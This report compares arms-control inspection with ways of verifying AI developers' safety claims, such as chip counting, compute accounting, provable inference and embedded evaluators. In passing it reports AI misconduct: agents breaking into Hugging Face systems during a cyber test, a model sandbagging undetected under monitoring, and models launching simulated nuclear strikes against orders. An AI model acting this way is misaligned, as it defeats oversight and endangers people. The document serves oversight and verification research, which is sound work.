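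Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 117 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biological threats and hacking. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields, and with open-weight models from other developers.

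The altered model did worse than o3. It was slightly better than the other open models at some biology tasks, but did not advance the state of the art by much. OpenAI used these findings to justify the release.

This test is in one way better than anything the inspectors had in Russia, because the researchers measured what an ill-intentioned owner could achieve instead of relying on the present owner's promises. OpenAI's standard resembles the treaty rule that compares a converted chemical plant with ordinary civilian ones, and it has a similar weakness. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each model can meet the standard while the danger from freely available models keeps rising.

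The result is also out of date in a way that a factory inspection would not be. Attackers in 2026 have better tools and training methods than OpenAI's researchers had in 2025, and anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can use them on the model. The test gave a reasonable estimate of the worst case at release, but the worst case may be more severe now.

In 2026, Anthropic investigated a similar question about a closed model by running biology tests on a copy of Mythos 5.1 with most of its usual refusals removed. These tests did not go as far, because Anthropic does not report training the copy to become better at making weapons. The results also apply to a different situation, since outsiders can alter gpt-oss today but would have to steal Mythos first.

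### Pausing a risky activity

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities as reasons for the company to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed a larger training run until 28 August, when it said new safety and security requirements were in place.

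A pause leaves the model weights, computers and staff in place, so a developer can resume almost at once. Iran took about a week to restart enrichment at Fordow, and inspectors saw it happen, but outsiders relied on OpenAI to tell them that it had restarted its training run.

OpenAI said it needed the pause to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It never claimed that the pause would reduce what its models could do, so the useful evidence is whether those safeguards improved. In a later simulation of the test that led to the break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the simulation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

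A promise to pause in the future is weaker than an actual pause. Anthropic committed to stop development if it could not show adequate safety before its models crossed a danger threshold, but in February 2026 it replaced that commitment with non-binding public goals. Sofi quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan may be right about the incentives, but if so, outsiders cannot predict whether a developer will pause without knowing what its rivals are doing.

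### How far AI developers resemble weapons laboratories

The biggest difference between an AI model and a laboratory's weapons material is how easily the model can be copied. The larger gpt-oss model takes up roughly 65 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary memory stick, and every copy works as well as the original. The nearest equivalent is a vial of seed culture, but unlike a file, a culture needs care and can die or mutate. Deleting a model in front of inspectors would not prove that no copy remained. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them.

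AI has almost no equivalent of the specialised equipment that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires owners to destroy. The same chips can run a model to find flaws in a bank's software or to attack the bank. UNMOVIC reached much the same conclusion about Iraq's biological equipment, so biology is a better guide here than chemistry. However, large models need a lot of computing power, which may leave records that investigators can use.

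Most AI developers never had a weapons programme to convert from, so "conversion" is also the wrong word for them. The Al Dawrah vaccine plant, which began as an innocent site, is a closer match than Al Hakam. There is no past weapons work to use as a baseline, so the baseline has to be a record of what the model can do without safeguards. The developer has to renew that record for each release because its next model is likely to be more capable than its last, whereas a disused weapons plant usually loses capability with age.

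The companies that publish such records are also few and unrepresentative. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, found that major developers managed risks inconsistently and with uneven transparency. Smaller firms commonly told them that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Even if every claim from OpenAI and Anthropic were true, those claims would give no assurance about companies that have made no claims.

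AI is easier to check than a laboratory in one respect, because testers can directly measure what a model can do. Weapons inspectors almost never get that kind of measurement. They could not have asked the staff at Stepnogorsk, for example, to make a batch of anthrax to see how long it took. A tester with access to a model can ask it to attack an isolated computer 250 times and count the successes, without harming anyone if the isolation holds. The result applies only to the version tested, with the tools and instructions the tester gave it.

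## Methods for checking an AI developer's claim

Researchers designed most methods for checking AI developers so that governments could enforce a treaty limiting the training of very powerful models. The methods are therefore better at measuring how much computing a developer does than at finding out what the computing is for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods for checking an AI developer's claims. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is a longer survey from Oxford. Scher is also one of its authors, so agreement between the two surveys is not fully independent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International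 AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states could work for AI.

No single method can test all five kinds of claim that developers make, except perhaps a well-placed whistleblower:

| Method | Claims it can help test | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating and counting chips | Risky activity paused | Inspectors could start now if governments let them in |
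| Records of computing work | Risky activity paused, if the activity is large | Mostly designs |
| Re-running samples of training | Dangerous knowledge left out | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Proof of which model answered | Dangerous help blocked, dangerous knowledge left out | Prototype |
| Private checks on secret data | Dangerous knowledge left out | Early tools, weak against a determined state |
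| Evaluators inside the company | Dangerous help blocked, dangerous knowledge left out, risky activity paused | First pilots |
| Contract and staff audits | No weapons work, defensive use only | Auditors know the methods but need access |
| Whistleblowers | Any of the five | Available now, but risky for the whistleblower |

### Finding and counting the chips

Large AI models need specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to spot. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none were removed. UN inspectors used tags and cameras in much the same way to monitor fermenters in Iraq.

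A chip could also report its own location. Several servers around the world would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in 2026, warns that a well-equipped attacker could extract the key from present chips and use it to fake the location.

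The three works disagree about how soon anyone could carry out these checks. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately. Krawec gives hardware inventories a low feasibility rating because there is no central body to demand them. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

Most of the disagreement is about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement and will open their buildings to inspectors, and they argue that such access can often make up for missing technology. The Oxford report deliberately assumes that states will use AI for secret work and need to protect it. If the Oxford report is right, inspectors could count chips, but few governments would accept the visits needed to learn what the chips are doing.

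The most feasible tool Krawec proposes is a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about information gathered without the other side's cooperation, because it reveals little about what a computer is calculating. The database would be most useful for finding inconsistencies, such as a company buying far more chips than its declared business needs. UNSCOM got its best evidence about Al Hakam from similar records from suppliers.

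### A computing balance

Once inspectors know how many chips a developer has, they can calculate how much computation the chips could have done and compare it with the amount the developer declares. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It works like the material balance for uranium, except that it counts arithmetic operations instead of kilograms.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity over 30 days:

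100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

The developer must then account for about 10^26 operations with training runs, experiments and answers to customers. If it has secretly trained a large model with 10^25 operations, it will have trouble explaining a tenth of the total.

Adapting a finished model for weapons work takes far less. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. For a model with 50 billion active parameters and a billion tokens of specialist text, that gives:

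6 × 50 billion × 1 billion = 3 × 10^20 operations

One such adaptation would use about three millionths of the cluster's monthly computation, or seven and a half seconds of its time. No plausible accounting system is that precise. If the chips ran at 41% of capacity instead of the declared 40%, the difference would be about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, enough for more than 8,000 such adaptations. Inspectors in South Africa had a similar problem because a small error in measuring the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, could hide enough uranium for a bomb.

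A large training run is much harder to hide within the same error. Hiding 10^26 operations in that one-point gap would take a developer more than three years. Accounting is therefore a reasonable way to check that a developer has paused a large run, as OpenAI said it did in the summer of 2026, but it is almost useless for showing that nobody has adapted a model for weapons.

Even that adaptation may be larger than necessary. The researchers who filtered knowledge of biological threats out of small models tried to restore it by training them on up to 300 million tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which the cluster in the example could do in a third of a second. A customer who asks a capable model for help doesn't need to train it.

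Other ways of policing large runs fail here for the same reason. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside it and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to customers but not to join other groups in training a giant model. However, one such group could complete the 50-billion-parameter adaptation alone in about an hour and 40 minutes.

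Accounting also depends on honest records and a complete list of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would copy all traffic into and out of a cluster so an inspector could later compare it with the declared work. The device is still a schematic design, and the paper does not cover undeclared computers. One undeclared server with eight of the chips in the example could do the weapons adaptation in about 26 hours, if the model fits in the server's memory.

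### Re-running samples of the training

An inspector who has a developer's training records can test them by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspector picks a copy at random, trains it on the data the developer says came next, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small differences between machines.

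This could test a developer's claim that it left dangerous knowledge out of a model. If the inspector can reproduce the model using only the declared data, and that data contains nothing about making pathogens, this is much stronger evidence than the developer's description of its filter. The test doesn't cover training that the developer never declared, or what someone later did with a copy.

An inspector needs more samples when less of the record is false. If a developer has falsified 1% of the intervals, about 300 random samples give a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified interval. If the developer has falsified only three millionths of the work, the same chance requires about a million samples, and the inspector would be repeating much of the training.

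Another obstacle is deciding whose computers to use, because developers won't send their data and weights to an inspector's laboratory and inspectors can't rely on the developer's own machines. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, which they concede is "a tall order". The Oxford report also depends on such a data centre, as well as new monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres.

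### Checking that it is the same model

A developer could show evaluators a harmless model and then serve customers a different one. Evaluators who access a model over the internet normally can't tell whether customers are getting the same one.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a possible solution called FlashProve, which the company built with academic and industry partners. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove mathematically that each reply came from the committed model. If evaluators and customers check against the same commitment, they know they are dealing with the same weights.

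Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. Proving replies took roughly 72 times as much GPU time as producing them normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds to check. No company would prove every reply at the 72-fold rate, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to its computing bill.

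The system is also unfinished. Anthropic does not promise that the published mathematics and the running code match exactly, so outsiders will have to examine both. But the public code is better evidence than a company's assurance because anyone can examine it.

A proof that covers only a model's weights leaves much unverified if the model's safety depends on filters. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so such a proof would be the same for both. An evaluator would also need evidence that the filters were running, for whom, and with what settings. A proof about one model cannot show that the developer has no other model elsewhere.

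### Private checks on secret data

Developers have good reasons to keep weights and training data secret, as states do with bomb designs. An inspector could still check the data using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. For example, the inspector could search a developer's training data for documents on nerve agents and receive only a count. Like the information barriers designed for plutonium, this would give the inspector a result without revealing the underlying data.

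Nvidia and Apple already sell chips with sealed environments. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could resist a well-resourced government, although a domestic regulator dealing with a company might find them good enough. The inspector also has to check, by re-running samples, that the data in the sealed environment is what the developer actually trained on.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest letting an AI system that both sides trust examine the secrets and report only its conclusion. Such a system could answer harder questions than a word search can, such as whether a set of customer requests looks like weapons research. But each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with it.

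Even a perfectly secure test can produce a wrong result if the model performs badly on purpose. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, known as sandbagging, as an open problem in evaluation.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before release, and Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier.

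Anthropic acted on the pledge within about a month. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted text.

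METR may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. These limits are understandable, since customers expect privacy. But without customer data, METR can't check who is using a model for what, so it can't test a claim that the model is used only for defense.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. But it has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

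OpenAI has gone less far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors:

- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months on this.
- METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately its monitoring.
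- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team only the access its assessment needs, rather than the general access of an employee. The criticism seems fair, because an assessor who sees only what is relevant to an agreed question is unlikely to come across something nobody thought to ask about. For much the same reason, the British and American teams in Russia disliked having to agree their objectives in advance.

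All four projects are also about whether models do what their developers intend, so a model that faithfully helped a weapons engineer could pass all four. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is a better starting point for checking a claim about weapons. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo wrote it to address the risk of models deceiving their developers, but an evaluator could test the claim "we do no weapons work" in the same way.

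Independence is also a problem, because the companies choose who examines them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

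METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an earlier review separate from the September pledge, gives an idea of what the public will get to read. It looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help rivals go faster too.

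He may be right, but the review was still useful because it let readers rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and they knew how much was missing. However, other experts could not repeat the reasoning, whereas they could repeat the reasoning about the growth medium at Al Hakam.

### The accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. This wording leaves open who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and whom it reports to.

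OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could carry out such an assessment without asking how the armed forces use a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing the act, so developers must describe how they use outside assessors but do not have to hire any. The act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves most American military use outside its main provisions.

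Courts can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify, which no embedded evaluator can do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the case is about safety, so the documents it produces may have nothing to do with weapons.

### Contracts, staff and whistleblowers

Auditors checking whether a developer does weapons work could begin with its contracts. They could compare the customer list with payments received, read the terms of government contracts, and check which staff hold security clearances or work at customers' offices. If a company says it has no military customers but pays 40 engineers to work at an air base, it would need to explain what they do there.

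Auditing a developer's contracts needs no new technology, since accountants already do most of this work for other purposes. Contracts provide evidence of purpose, while chip counts and computing records provide little. But a contract may give the purpose only as "data analysis", and a customer can buy access through a reseller. To check a claim of defensive use, auditors would also have to compare contracts with samples of what customers actually asked the model to do, which METR may not see.

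Staff know things that aren't recorded in any contract. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well and to cover a wide range of claims. The Soviet case supports this view, since the West learned more about the Soviet biological programme from Vladimir Pasechnik than it had from satellites. An insider could reveal a small adaptation for weapons work that an accounting of computing use would miss.

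Insiders must be willing to talk, though. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other insiders from talking.

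Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also give it some control over whether employees' statements against it are published. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

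California's act forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. It mainly protects people whose job is to manage those dangers, so an engineer on a sales team who learned of a weapons project might not be covered.

### Why military systems are the hardest to check

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured each missile's neutron signature to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that an AI model has no equivalent signature. Its weights and code give no outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or carry out a strike that its commanders told it to refuse.

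One way to check a developer's claim is to test how the model behaves. In one experiment, researchers put five language models in charge of simulated countries, and all five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In another, which used twelve newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. These results are good reason to worry about the models tested, but those were ordinary commercial models in war games. An inspector would need to test the version the military uses, with its real instructions and its links to other systems. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

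Secrecy rules out most of the other methods. The computers sit on military networks, the records are classified, and staff who talk about them may go to prison. The developer may also lack access, as Anthropic may with the government's version of Claude. A government that holds the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests. According to the MIRI summary, no current defence can stop a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing a model's trained behaviour.

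Harack and colleagues judge that agreements on AI-enabled weapons can be verified only to a "very limited" extent today, and to a "limited" extent after five years of serious work. They are much more hopeful about data centres, which stay in one place and often do civilian work. Drones are harder to check because they move, may carry their models with them, and have owners who will not let a rival examine how they pick targets.

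*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, makes many of the same points as the Help Net Security report. It proposes that participating countries start by monitoring how much computing power goes into military AI and protecting the monitoring equipment against tampering. The paper argues that countries may accept this more readily than limits on all advanced AI, because it would leave civilian development alone.

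The proposal depends on computing power predicting risk better for military systems than for AI in general, a hypothesis that the paper says still needs testing. It may hold for a military that trains its own giant models, but is much less likely to hold for one that buys a finished civilian model and adapts it, as American forces can through partnerships between arms companies and AI developers. Most of the computing would then appear in the civilian records, and the military part could be as small as the adaptation that took seven and a half seconds. Inspectors would also have to decide which computers count as military, although a single data centre may serve a hospital and an air force on the same day.
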